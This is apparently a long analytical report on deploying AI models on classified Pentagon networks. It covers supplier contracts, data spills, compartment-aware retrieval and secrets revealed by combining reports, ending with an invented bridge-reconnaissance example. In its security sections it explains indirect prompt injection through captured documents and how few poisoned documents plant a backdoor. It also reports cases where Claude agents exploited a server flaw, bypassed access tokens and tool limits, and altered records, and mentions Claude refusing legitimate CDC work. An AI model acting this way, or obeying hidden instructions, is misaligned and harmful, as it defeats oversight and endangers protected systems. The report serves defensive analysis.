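| Nvidia and Reflection | The government, if it runs open weights itself | No, if the government runs the model | Cannot recall a copy | Depends on the license |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | Usually the model's developer or the customer | Cleared administrators might, within DISA's rules | Contract text not public | Contract text not public |
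| Anthropic, before its removal | Anthropic trained the model; its monitor could not block use | No | Could not shut down an installed model | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare |

### What "lawful operational use" rules out

Read literally, the phrase in the May release rules out only illegal uses. The department could not use a model to wiretap Americans without legal authority, or to plan an attack that violates the law of war. A company that signs on these terms gets no promise beyond the legal limits that already protect the public.

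Two of the most disputed uses are at least partly lawful. No statute prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren points out. The main restriction is Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define what level is appropriate, and the department can rewrite it. The department also buys commercial datasets that include personal information about Americans. A model could connect one person's location records, purchases and social contacts in minutes, much faster than someone searching by hand. Anthropic had this sort of change in mind when it argued that the law is out of date.

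Inside a classified program, the department's own lawyers normally decide what is lawful, so the department applies that standard to itself. A company could object only if it knew about the use, and even then its contract might not allow it to. Courts rarely see such disputes. This doesn't mean that the department's lawyers would approve abuses, and military legal review is often serious.

The documents also use slightly different phrases. Hegseth ordered "any lawful use", OpenAI's contract has "all lawful purposes", Google's reportedly has "any lawful government purpose", and the May release has "lawful operational use". "Operational" could be narrower than "government" if it excludes purely administrative work, but the press office probably did not intend a distinction.

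### The department's case

Michael has made two separate arguments, one of which is for having many suppliers. He told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. This argument is convincing because the lead among AI developers changes often, and a model can be hard to replace once people depend on it. Moving most classified work off Claude took six months. Kahn added that people who can compare several models learn more quickly where each one goes wrong.

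The other argument is that a supplier should accept every lawful use. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, objects to companies "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not the head of an AI company. It would also be dangerous for a commander to discover during an operation that a tool will not do something the plan depends on.

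A few facts support this worry. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency's work on diseases was legitimate. Michael has also testified that, in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but no commander would want to depend on getting an exception by phone.

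However, the disease agency was not using the government version of the model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had ever acted to stop a military use, and it could not have done so if it had no access to the installed model. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government later backed away from that claim and argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery. Any developer of proprietary models, including those that replaced Anthropic, could do that in its next update.

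The case for many suppliers therefore does not depend on the case for unrestricted use. With many suppliers, any one company's restrictions matter less because the department can send the work to a model without them. Fudan University makes a similar point about the May agreements. If a company's limits can no longer stop a mission, the department has less reason to insist on removing them, and the company has less reason to think they protect anyone.

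Companies may hesitate to ask for new limits in their classified contracts anyway, because they might now lose much more than the contract. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the panel's decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group, describes greater uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic and the trade group both have an interest in the outcome.

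### Questions from Congress

Warren objected in her July letter that an "any lawful use" standard "leaves the door wide open to gross violations of domestic civil liberties". She also suspected that the department was using the new agreements to pressure Anthropic, citing a New York Times report that some officials hoped they would. She criticized the department for offering the number of people using AI as its evidence of success. That criticism seems fair, since usage counts don't show whether the answers were right.

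Answers to her questions would fill many of the gaps in the table above. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether any of them received narrower language that the department had refused Anthropic, and how the department tests one company's model against another's. She wanted to know why the department chose Reflection, a company with no public model, and whether any official had been in touch with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives about the award. The letter presents no evidence that anyone had. She also asked whether the department uses AI to analyze bulk data about Americans, a concern that ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, had raised in a brief supporting Anthropic.

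Warren confusingly calls the commercial data that the department buys "incidental collection", a term intelligence officials normally use for Americans' communications that they pick up while monitoring a foreigner. Buying location records is a separate practice with separate rules, so a department lawyer could truthfully deny one while the department does the other.

She asked for answers by 20 July and complained that the department had given Congress no details in response to a letter in March. The department may have answered her privately, but the texts did not become public that summer.

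Concern in Congress extends beyond Democrats. At a Senate hearing in May, Republican Joni Ernst worried that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than Directive 3000.09 anticipated, according to a Military Times report relayed by Fudan University. The administration had asked to raise its autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion. Michael agreed that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

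He may not have meant the same thing as Ernst or Warren. An update could add safeguards for AI-assisted targeting or remove steps that slow it down. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act's provisions on AI model security and common testing standards don't settle which uses are acceptable. Unless Congress passes a law on that, the department can change the directive by itself, which may change what "lawful" means in these contracts.

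## What can still go wrong inside a closed network?

Isolation protects a classified model mainly against people outside the network. An attacker on the internet can't log in to it, send it prompts or probe its software, because no ordinary route connects the two. Isolation also makes data harder to steal. Someone who tricks a commercial chatbot into revealing a document may be able to have the text sent to an outside website immediately. On SIPRNet, the thief would have to carry the text out, photograph the screen or find a flaw in one of the guarded gateways.

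This protection has failed before. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malicious code spread through classified and unclassified systems. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, described the breach in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). A closed network that runs AI needs a steady supply of new documents, software and model updates, so its staff have more incoming files to check.

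Most of the remaining problems come from people and things allowed on the network: the users, the documents they read, the model, and the people who maintain the model.

### Data spills

A data spill can start with an ordinary mistake, such as an officer pasting a paragraph from a Top Secret report into a chat on SIPRNet. The officer may be allowed to read the paragraph, but the chat service is not authorized to hold anything above Secret. The same thing could happen with email, though AI tools probably encourage more pasting. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. That official was referring to GenAI.mil, where the same mistake would put classified text on an unclassified system.

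Organizations used to clean up a spill by taking the affected disks offline and wiping them. DISA considers this unworkable in a cloud, because many customers share the storage and the provider's software copies data so widely that nobody may know which disks hold the text. Where the customer controls how its data is stored, DISA instead requires "cryptographic erase", in which the customer deletes the key to the already encrypted file, leaving the data on the disk unreadable. A unit that holds its own keys can do this without telling the provider about the spill. For most finished applications, such as a chatbot, the provider must supply tools that let the customer delete or encrypt individual files and records.

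Deleting a key disposes only of the copies it protects. DISA warns about backups, mirrored storage and unencrypted text in a running machine's memory, and an AI service makes several more copies.

| Where a copy may remain | What gets rid of it |
|---|---|
| The uploaded file | Deleting its encryption key |
| Backups and mirrored storage | Deleting the keys for those copies as well |
| Chat history and logs | Deleting the records, or the keys that protect them |
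| The search index | Removing the passage and the numbers computed from it |
| Caches and working memory | Clearing them, or restarting the service |
| Answers that colleagues saved | Tracing and deleting each one |
| A model trained on the text | Going back to a version from before the training |

The search index is easy to miss when cleaning up a spill. It stores each passage as numbers that people can't read, but software can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from them. Saved answers take more work to clean up, since the spilled paragraph may have ended up in three colleagues' briefings. Finding those briefings is much easier if the service records which passages went into each answer.

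*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that some secure systems erase questions and answers as soon as a session ends. That leaves less to clean up after a spill, but it also destroys the evidence of who saw the spilled text and of anyone misusing the model. It is probably better to keep the logs for a fixed period and encrypt each conversation with its own key, so that staff can erase one conversation by deleting its key without losing the rest.

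### Training on classified data

None of these methods removes one report from a trained model. Training spreads each document's influence across the weights, so no part of the file holds a single report, and deleting the key to the whole file would destroy the model. Researchers have developed techniques to make models "unlearn" specific information, but these provide far less assurance than deleting a key. The dependable remedy is to discard the model and train again from a copy that was never trained on the document.

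The department may need that remedy because it plans to allow this kind of training. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train copies of their models in accredited data centers. The training data could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The department would still own the data, and company employees would need clearances to see any of it. The department intends to run a trial with unclassified data first.

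Training a model on military reports could help it learn abbreviations, formats and recurring patterns that are hard to supply through retrieval. In an interview with German, Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the choice "kind of a Catch-22" because a model that learns enough to be useful would hold too much information, while one that learns less couldn't do its job.

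The danger depends on who uses the model. If it is trained on general Secret reports and all its users have Secret clearances, a leak between users breaks the need-to-know rule but exposes nothing above their clearance. If it is trained on compartmented reports, every user would need access to every compartment in the training data, which might leave almost no users.

Engineers can reduce the problem by training a small add-on file, called an adapter, for each compartment and leaving the main weights unchanged. The service loads each adapter only for people in its compartment. After a spill, staff can delete the affected adapter and train a new one for far less than the cost of training a whole model. This only works if engineers never mix compartments in one adapter and keep a list of the documents used to train each one.

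### Need-to-know

Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." An analyst working on Iraq could ask for the real names of covert sources in Asia. Raymond has an interest in the problem because he runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for secure AI systems, but he describes it accurately.

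The usual remedy is to keep secrets out of the model and let it retrieve documents only from libraries that the user has clearance for. In German's example, the Iraq analyst can ask about warships in the Persian Gulf, and the system searches a library of recent classified reports on Navy deployments there. A question about China gets no classified answer because the library has no classified documents about China.

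Separate libraries are simple but allow only coarse control over access. In a larger shared library, software has to check the user's permissions for each passage, and it matters whether the check comes before or after the search. Suppose the model receives the ten passages that best match a question about a port, and eight of the ten best matches in the whole library belong to a compartment the analyst isn't in.

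- **Filtering before the search.** The software ranks only the passages the analyst may read, so the model gets the ten best of those.
- **Filtering after the search.** The software ranks everything, takes the top ten and throws away the eight forbidden ones. The model answers from two passages, even though the library has other useful passages that the analyst is allowed to see.

Filtering results after retrieval can also leak a little information. An analyst who gets two results for one port and ten for every other port may guess that the first port is involved in something secret. Engineers could make short result lists less common by retrieving a hundred passages before filtering, but they would be guessing at the right number to retrieve.

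Filtering first is the better default, but it can make the search slower or less accurate because the shortcuts that speed up large indexes are often designed for searching the whole collection. Screening the finished answer for forbidden words can't replace either method, since the model could paraphrase a secret.

Caches need the same care because a service may reuse stored results when several people ask similar questions. If users with different permissions share a cache, one could receive an answer built from documents that only another is allowed to read.

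Outdated file permissions are probably a bigger problem in practice. Files on a shared drive are often open to far more people than need them. This did little harm while nobody could find the files, but searching by meaning makes them easy to find. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, many of them copied from SIPRNet, where anyone with a clearance and an account could reach them. A model could help someone with that kind of access pick out the most damaging files. But if someone reads the model's logs, they could also spot a user asking about subjects far outside their job.

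The Air Force wants software to do more of this separation. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the service's AI-First Strategy prioritizes automated multi-level security. A multi-level system holds information of different classifications together and shows each user only the part they are permitted to see. People would no longer have to switch between terminals, but a wrong label could show Top Secret information to someone with only a Secret clearance. Separate networks make that mistake much harder.

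### When Secret facts add up to a Top Secret answer

Permission filters check documents one at a time, so they can't catch a secret that appears only when someone puts several documents together. The executive order on classification recognizes this problem for collections of unclassified items, and the same reasoning applies one level up. Take four invented Secret documents:

1. A maintenance report says that a submarine will leave dry dock on 3 June with an unusual attachment on its hull.
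2. A supply order sends cold-water diving equipment to the same dock.
3. A travel record shows two specialists in undersea cables joining the crew.
4. A weather request asks for ice forecasts for one strait from 10 to 14 June.

An officer allowed to read all four documents asks the model what the submarine will be doing in June, and gets the answer that it will probably be working on a cable in that strait between the 10th and the 14th. If that mission is Top Secret, the answer is a data spill on a Secret network, even though nobody brought in a forbidden document and every permission check worked as designed.

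A person could have reached the same conclusion, but few people see a maintenance report, a supply order, a travel record and a weather request side by side. A model with retrieval can bring them together in seconds. No one could check every combination in advance, because 1,000 documents can form more than 41 billion groups of four.

Officials can list the connections they know are sensitive, such as a submarine's name with a place and a date, and have software compare each answer with the list before the user sees it. This check won't catch a connection nobody expected. If the software blocks only correct guesses about secret missions, a user can also learn which guesses are correct by seeing which ones it blocks. It therefore has to block wrong guesses of the same kind too, which makes the model less useful.

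Blocking or upgrading everything doubtful would also cause problems, because the order tells officials to choose the lower classification when they have significant doubt. The best option is probably to hold a doubtful response until someone with a higher clearance can review it on a system approved for the higher level. This would be slow and would require reviewers that many headquarters don't have.

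The department is now trying AI on classification itself. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a memo that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued on 5 October. The memo orders that, within six months, the department begin a small first deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. These are decisions to classify something for the first time, and they have been reserved for specially designated officials.

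It is unclear how much the AI would decide. A "reference" could be a database of decisions that people still make, with AI helping them search it and draft new entries, or a system that makes the decisions. The department did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models the pilot would use.

The department has good reason to change how it classifies information. In an August notice to industry, officials said hundreds of people do this work using dated programs, with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could help with misclassification, but that an AI-backed system might also make mistakes faster. If such a system mislabeled 1% of the backlog, 1.4 million pages would have the wrong marking.

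Wallin also raised the combination problem in declassification, where an adversary pieces together a secret from separately declassified documents. Faster declassification would supply more of the pieces. A complete digital record of classification decisions could help, because software could check an answer or a proposed release against current guidance. But the record would also show what the department considers secret, which would make it an attractive target.

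### Hostile text in collected documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to treat the two differently, but this separation is not as strict as the one between commands and entries in a well-built database. The model can therefore follow an instruction that appears in a document. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't need to use the model directly. Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues demonstrated it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) by hiding instructions in text that Microsoft's Bing Chat and other applications would read.

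Intelligence work is unusually exposed to instructions hidden in documents, since adversaries write much of the material. An opponent who expects a laptop to be captured could add an instruction to its files for AI models to leave a certain unit out of their summaries. The military would then copy the files onto the closed network itself. Import filters look for malicious code, so an ordinary sentence would pass.

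Isolation limits the damage. The attacker can't see the result, revise the hidden text after a failure, or easily get secrets out. A misleading summary is more likely, and omissions are especially hard to notice because the reader doesn't know what was left out. If the model can edit records or send messages, the hidden text might make it do those things too.

Defenses that try to recognize or resist hostile text have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had let almost no attacks through in their original evaluations. Newer models may do better, but it would be unwise to rely on that when a model reads captured documents.

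Designers are safer assuming that some hostile text will work and limiting what it can do. A model that reads captured material should not be able to change records, send messages or search unrelated compartments. In one design, a model with no tools copies names, dates and places into a fixed form, and a second model with more access sees only the completed form. The form leaves little room for hostile instructions, but it loses some nuance and can still pass on false information.

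Analysts can catch invented claims by reading the source passage for each important statement. To catch omissions, they need to search the documents another way, such as by keyword.

### Tampered training data and model files

An attacker can also tamper with a model before it reaches the closed network. Adding text to the training data may create a backdoor that leaves the model behaving normally until a particular phrase appears in its input.

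Poisoning a model's training data takes fewer documents than many people had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added documents in which a trigger phrase came before random text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model trained on about 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents.

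The 250 documents had about 420,000 tokens in total. The largest model's training data had about 260 billion, so the share was:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If the attack had needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, the attacker would have had to place 260 million tokens. One person could publish 250 web pages, but would still have to get them into the training data.

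The experiment is good evidence that a large training set does not dilute this kind of poison. It is weaker evidence about the models the Pentagon uses, which are probably much larger than 13 billion weights and go through further training that might weaken a backdoor. Gibberish is also easy to notice. A model that quietly misreported one country's ships would be more dangerous, and might take more documents to produce.

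Neither isolation nor a file hash helps against this kind of backdoor. The attacker doesn't need access to the closed network to activate it, because the trigger phrase could arrive in a captured document. No public evidence shows that anyone has done this to a military model.

Engineers can detect later tampering by checking the model's hash against the correct value, as long as they get that value from the developer by a separate, trusted route. This matters most for open models, since anyone can alter a copy and post it under a similar name.

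Developers can screen training data for odd repeated phrases, and the department can test models with unusual inputs, but testers can't try every possible phrase. Comparing answers from two companies' models is a useful check for important work, but it isn't fully independent because both models probably trained on much of the same public web, including any poisoned pages.

Training a model on classified material would give adversaries another way to influence it, because reports on them often quote their own words. But the department would know exactly which documents it had used and could inspect them, which is hardly possible for the whole web.

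### Support staff

A rule about access can fail to cover the person who controls the work. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft's engineers in China passed instructions to digital escorts, who entered the commands in the department's systems. DISA's ban on foreign access didn't prevent this, because only the escorts had access. An escort who can't tell a routine repair from a harmful script adds little protection.

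The reporting concerned Impact Levels 4 and 5, where the rule change that followed in September 2025 mattered most. GenAI.mil operates at Level 5, so the change is relevant to the chatbots most of the department's personnel use.

Citizenship rules don't remove the problem at Level 6. Cleared administrators there still install patches, scripts and model updates that other people wrote, some of them perhaps abroad. Administrators who don't understand what they are installing are in much the same position as the escorts. Cleared citizens can also be careless or dishonest.

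The best defenses are the old practices of having a second person approve risky changes, granting privileges only temporarily, and recording every command. The second person has to know the software well enough to refuse a bad change, and few people have both that knowledge and a clearance.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can cause a security incident without any attacker. If a restriction blocks one way of completing its task, the agent may use its tools to look for another.

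Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, gives recent examples. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and sometimes used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

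These incidents happened on the open internet, during tests and Anthropic's internal work, and did not involve a model attacking a classified network. Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal and considered them significantly less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, fits the software flaw better than the mistaken form. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the findings.

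The department has replaced Claude in its ordinary classified systems, but this kind of behavior is unlikely to be limited to one company's models. The access tokens are the most relevant detail because, on a closed network, a similar barrier might be the only thing keeping an agent out of a compartment its user isn't allowed to see.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows what an agent might be able to do if it looked for a way around its restrictions. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. The designers had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately left a way in, according to the abstract of the institute's *Cyber Testing of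 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The test conditions favored the models. The institute ran the test with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The testers had also asked the models to break in, so the result is evidence that they are able to, but not of how often a model would do so unasked.

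Some of those conditions might also apply on SIPRNet. An agent there would have the advantage of starting with a legitimate account inside the network, and the department might have its supplier loosen the safeguards for military work. A real network should have defenders, though they may be watching for intruders rather than for an approved AI service. In response to the test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. For the Pentagon, the result strengthens the case for isolating its networks from outside attackers and for being careful about what it lets agents do inside them.

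Maven users have newer versions of ChatGPT, but the department has not said which ones or whether they can act as agents. It clearly wants more agents. In July its GenAI.mil task force taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build them, according to a Navy photo caption published with Vincent's article. One official complained that the platform lacks connections to other software, but this also limits the harm an agent could do there.

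OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. If so, Astra is less likely to break into networks without authorization, even though it is much better at breaking into them. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, and a rare failure by a very capable agent could do more damage than frequent failures by a weak one.

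The limits should therefore be built into the systems around the agent as well as its instructions. An agent that only needs to read fuel reports should have an account that can't open anything else, and a person should approve any action that is hard to reverse. The configuration also needs testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's monitors found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the walled-off test environment, in the recent internal evaluations that used it. They found several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

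Access limits don't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. Anthropic has collected case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. An agent that maintains a database has to be able to edit it, so the department would need a log that the agent can't change and someone to compare that log with the agent's account of its work.

Anthropic has also added a classifier designed to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action from running, ends the task and alerts a human. On a closed network, that alert would have to reach, at any hour, someone who has the right clearance and knows enough about the mission to tell an escape attempt from an unusual but legitimate request.

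## What do "data synthesis" and "situational understanding" mean in practice?

The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* says the purpose of the agreements is for the companies' models to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making". Of these phrases, the Army formally defines only "situational understanding". Army doctrine discusses decision-making at length, but "data synthesis" could mean almost any work that combines information. The verbs don't clarify much, because nobody can measure whether a model has "elevated" a commander's understanding without first deciding how to judge that understanding.

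### The Army's terms

The U.S. Army's 2019 manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0*, defines situational understanding as "the product of applying analysis and judgment to relevant information" to work out how the operational and mission variables relate. Operational variables are broad conditions such as politics, economics and infrastructure. Mission variables are the mission, the enemy, terrain and weather, the troops and time available, and civil considerations, which include the civilian population.

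The same definition appears in the U.S. Army's dictionary, *Operational Terms*. Under the dictionary's labeling rules, the entry has no counterpart for the armed forces as a whole. The department therefore used an Army term in a release about every service, and a Navy officer might reasonably understand it a little differently.

The dictionary does not define "situational awareness", although the phrase appears in other definitions. The usual distinction between awareness and understanding comes from Major Brad Dostal, an Army lessons-learned analyst quoted in *Cutting-Edge Video Solutions Essential for Enhanced Situational Awareness* (Chrysostomou, 2020). Awareness is "a constant, clear mental picture" of the situation, and understanding comes from applying analysis and judgment to that picture. The quotation is secondhand, from a defense supplier's website, but it fits the Army's own definition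 well.

The Battle of Austerlitz in 1805, which the U.S. Army uses as a case study, illustrates the difference between awareness and understanding. Napoleon let the Russian and Austrian commanders see that he had fewer troops and that a single division held his right flank. They saw this correctly and attacked the flank, which Napoleon wanted because it drew their forces away from the center. Their awareness was good, but they did not understand why the flank was weak.

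A common operational picture is a display of relevant information that more than one command shares. It is usually a digital map but can be a paper map with overlays. Commanders reach situational understanding by applying judgment to this picture. The Army warns that late reports, mistakes and enemy deception can make part or all of the picture wrong. It also tells staffs to leave out details that don't bear on the commander's decisions, so a model that adds every available report to the map could make the picture worse.

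### What "data synthesis" can cover

Army doctrine has four levels of meaning: data, information, knowledge and understanding. Processing turns raw observations into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and judgment turns knowledge into understanding. The definition of understanding uses "synthesized" to refer to combining knowledge. "Data synthesis" therefore pairs the lowest level, data, with an activity from the highest, understanding, and gives little idea of how much of the work the department expects a model to do.

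Two terms in the Army's dictionary are close in meaning to "data synthesis." "Processing, exploitation, and dissemination" means turning collected data into usable information and distributing it. "All-source intelligence" means combining intelligence from all relevant sources to analyze a situation. Data scientists also use "data synthesis" to mean generating artificial data, but the department almost certainly did not mean that.

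In practice the phrase can cover at least five tasks.

| Task | What a model might do | Main difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | Put an intercepted radio call into English | The reader may not know the language |
| Summarizing | Reduce 40 patrol reports to a page | Omissions are hard to see |
| Matching | Decide that two reports describe the same truck | A wrong match makes two things look like one |
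| Flagging contradictions | Point out that one report has a bridge standing and another has it destroyed | Reports may differ because time has passed |
| Drafting an assessment | Write that an enemy unit will probably move tonight | The draft depends on all the earlier steps |

Matching probably deserves the most suspicion. Once software has merged two trucks into one record, later steps use that record as fact, and the final summary may not show the merge.

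### How Maven Smart System works

Maven Smart System is the best public example of these tasks in military use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because it had far more drone video than analysts could watch. "Maven" still refers to the wider program, which also includes target-recognition software, while Maven Smart System is the platform people use. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at the think tank CSIS, described it to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay" that fuses information from many sources.

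The most detailed public account is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on unpublished Palantir documents, official demonstrations and Katrina Manson's book on the project. The table divides the system's work into steps.

| Step | What happens | Does it need a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Satellite images, drone video, radar, signals and written reports arrive | No |
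| Detecting | Specialized vision models mark possible vehicles, people or weapons | No |
| Combining | Software turns the results into records on a shared map | No |
| Retrieving | Software finds the records that bear on a question | Only for questions in ordinary language |
| Answering and drafting | The model summarizes, looks for patterns or proposes options | Yes |
| Ranking weapons | A recommendation algorithm compares the aircraft or other weapons available | No |
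| Deciding | A person accepts, changes or rejects the result | No |

In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Many sensors use their own data formats, so the system needs a shared data model, which is a set of agreed record types such as "vehicle", "bridge" and "unit". The system can then attach a drone's detection and a patrol's written report to the same vehicle record, each with its own time and place.

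A possible target in a video appears inside a yellow box, and a person can confirm or correct the label. Vision models can also do simple counts, such as the number of vehicles in an image. They learn narrow tasks from specialized image collections, whereas a language model learns from a much broader range of text.

Much of what the department calls data synthesis existed before chatbots. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analyzing it. Those figures sound like a rough impression, but if they are close, most of the possible time savings came from putting the data in one place. The Army is pursuing the same idea in its own command system, Next Generation Command and Control. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that the system replaces separate tools for artillery, logistics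 and airspace with unified data.

CSIS found that language models appear to add two main abilities. Users can ask questions in ordinary language instead of learning menus and filters, and the model can look for patterns across thousands of detections that vision models have made over time. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

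Palantir's documents describe several tools that use these abilities. Maven Threads lets people analyze documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio offers assistants that can access an organization's own information. Another feature uses a language model to search the disclosure rules, helping staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. This work is slow and text-heavy, so it probably suits a language model better than finding a tank in a photograph does.

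There is little evidence of how often people use these tools. A well-known 2023 Palantir demonstration, in which an analyst questions an assistant and then acts on its proposals, illustrated planned features. The CSIS account dates from when the tools used Claude as their language model. Emil Michael said in September that Maven had since moved to ChatGPT and Grok, so some details may have changed.

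A language model in this chain often works from the vision models' labels instead of the images themselves. If a detector has labeled a relief truck as military, the language model may produce a clear, well-argued summary based on that error.

### Twelve reports about a bridge

Suppose a brigade commander wants to know whether an enemy column will cross a certain bridge before dawn. Army staffs call a question like this a commander's critical information requirement, meaning the commander needs the answer to make a timely decision. In this invented example, the staff has twelve reports by 18:40.

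| No. | Time | Source | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:10 | Satellite photo | The bridge is standing and has two spans |
| 2 | 15:20 | Social media post | Photo of a collapsed bridge with three spans, captioned with this bridge's name |
| 3 | 16:05 | Drone video | 12 vehicles parked in woods 24 km east; software labels three as armored |
| 4 | 16:20 | Radio intercept | An enemy officer asks to cross "after dark" |
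| 5 | 16:40 | Informant | The bridge is down, according to a friend who read it online |
| 6 | 17:15 | Radar satellite | 14 vehicles moving west, 9 km east of the bridge |
| 7 | 17:20 | Aid organization | 11 relief trucks will use the road between 17:00 and 19:00 |
| 8 | 17:40 | Patrol | The sound of about 20 engines, direction uncertain |
| 9 | 18:00 | Partner army | It destroyed a convoy of 12 vehicles at 17:50; no location given |
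| 10 | 18:10 | Engineers' file | The bridge could carry 30 tonnes two years ago |
| 11 | 18:25 | Drone thermal video | 13 vehicles halted 2 km east of the bridge, types unclear |
| 12 | 18:40 | Radio intercept | "The heavy ones must go round" |

A model would first translate the intercepts and the post, and put all times and places into the same format. It could then compare the reports on the bridge. Two of them describe it as destroyed, but the informant's friend was probably repeating the post, so they count as one source. The photo in the post also shows a bridge with three spans, and this one has two. The two intercepts suggest that the enemy expects to use the bridge for its lighter vehicles, which fits the weight limit. A careful draft would list the bridge as probably standing but last seen four and a half hours ago.

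The convoy is harder to identify. The vehicles in the woods could be the ones on the radar image, since 15 km in 70 minutes is about 13 km/h, a plausible speed on a bad road. They could also be the ones now halted near the bridge. But the relief trucks are due on the same road at the same time, and 11 trucks with a few escort cars would look much the same on radar. The halted vehicles are probably the relief convoy if the partner army destroyed the enemy column, but they could be the enemy if it hit the relief convoy by mistake.

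A good summary of these twelve reports would keep both explanations for the halted vehicles, list the reports for and against each, and recommend asking the partner army where it struck. Synthesis can't do much more with these reports. It would be a mistake to average the counts and report an enemy convoy of about 15 vehicles waiting to cross.

The network's classification also affects the answer. If the intercepts are Top Secret, a service at Impact Level 6 can use only the other ten reports. It would have no direct evidence that the enemy plans to cross, and users might not know that anything was missing.

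To understand the situation, the commander has to relate the summary to facts that none of the reports contain. Her own brigade needs the bridge at dawn, so she doesn't want to destroy it. She also knows of a ford 6 km upstream, where "the heavy ones" might cross. She has only one drone available, so she sends it to the ford, which she can't check by phone, and has an officer call the aid organization to settle the question of the halted vehicles.

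At 19:05 the aid organization confirms that the halted vehicles are its 11 trucks and two cars. The drivers had stopped because they read the false post saying the bridge was down, and the halt made the convoy look like an enemy column waiting for dark. The commander still doesn't know where the armored vehicles are.

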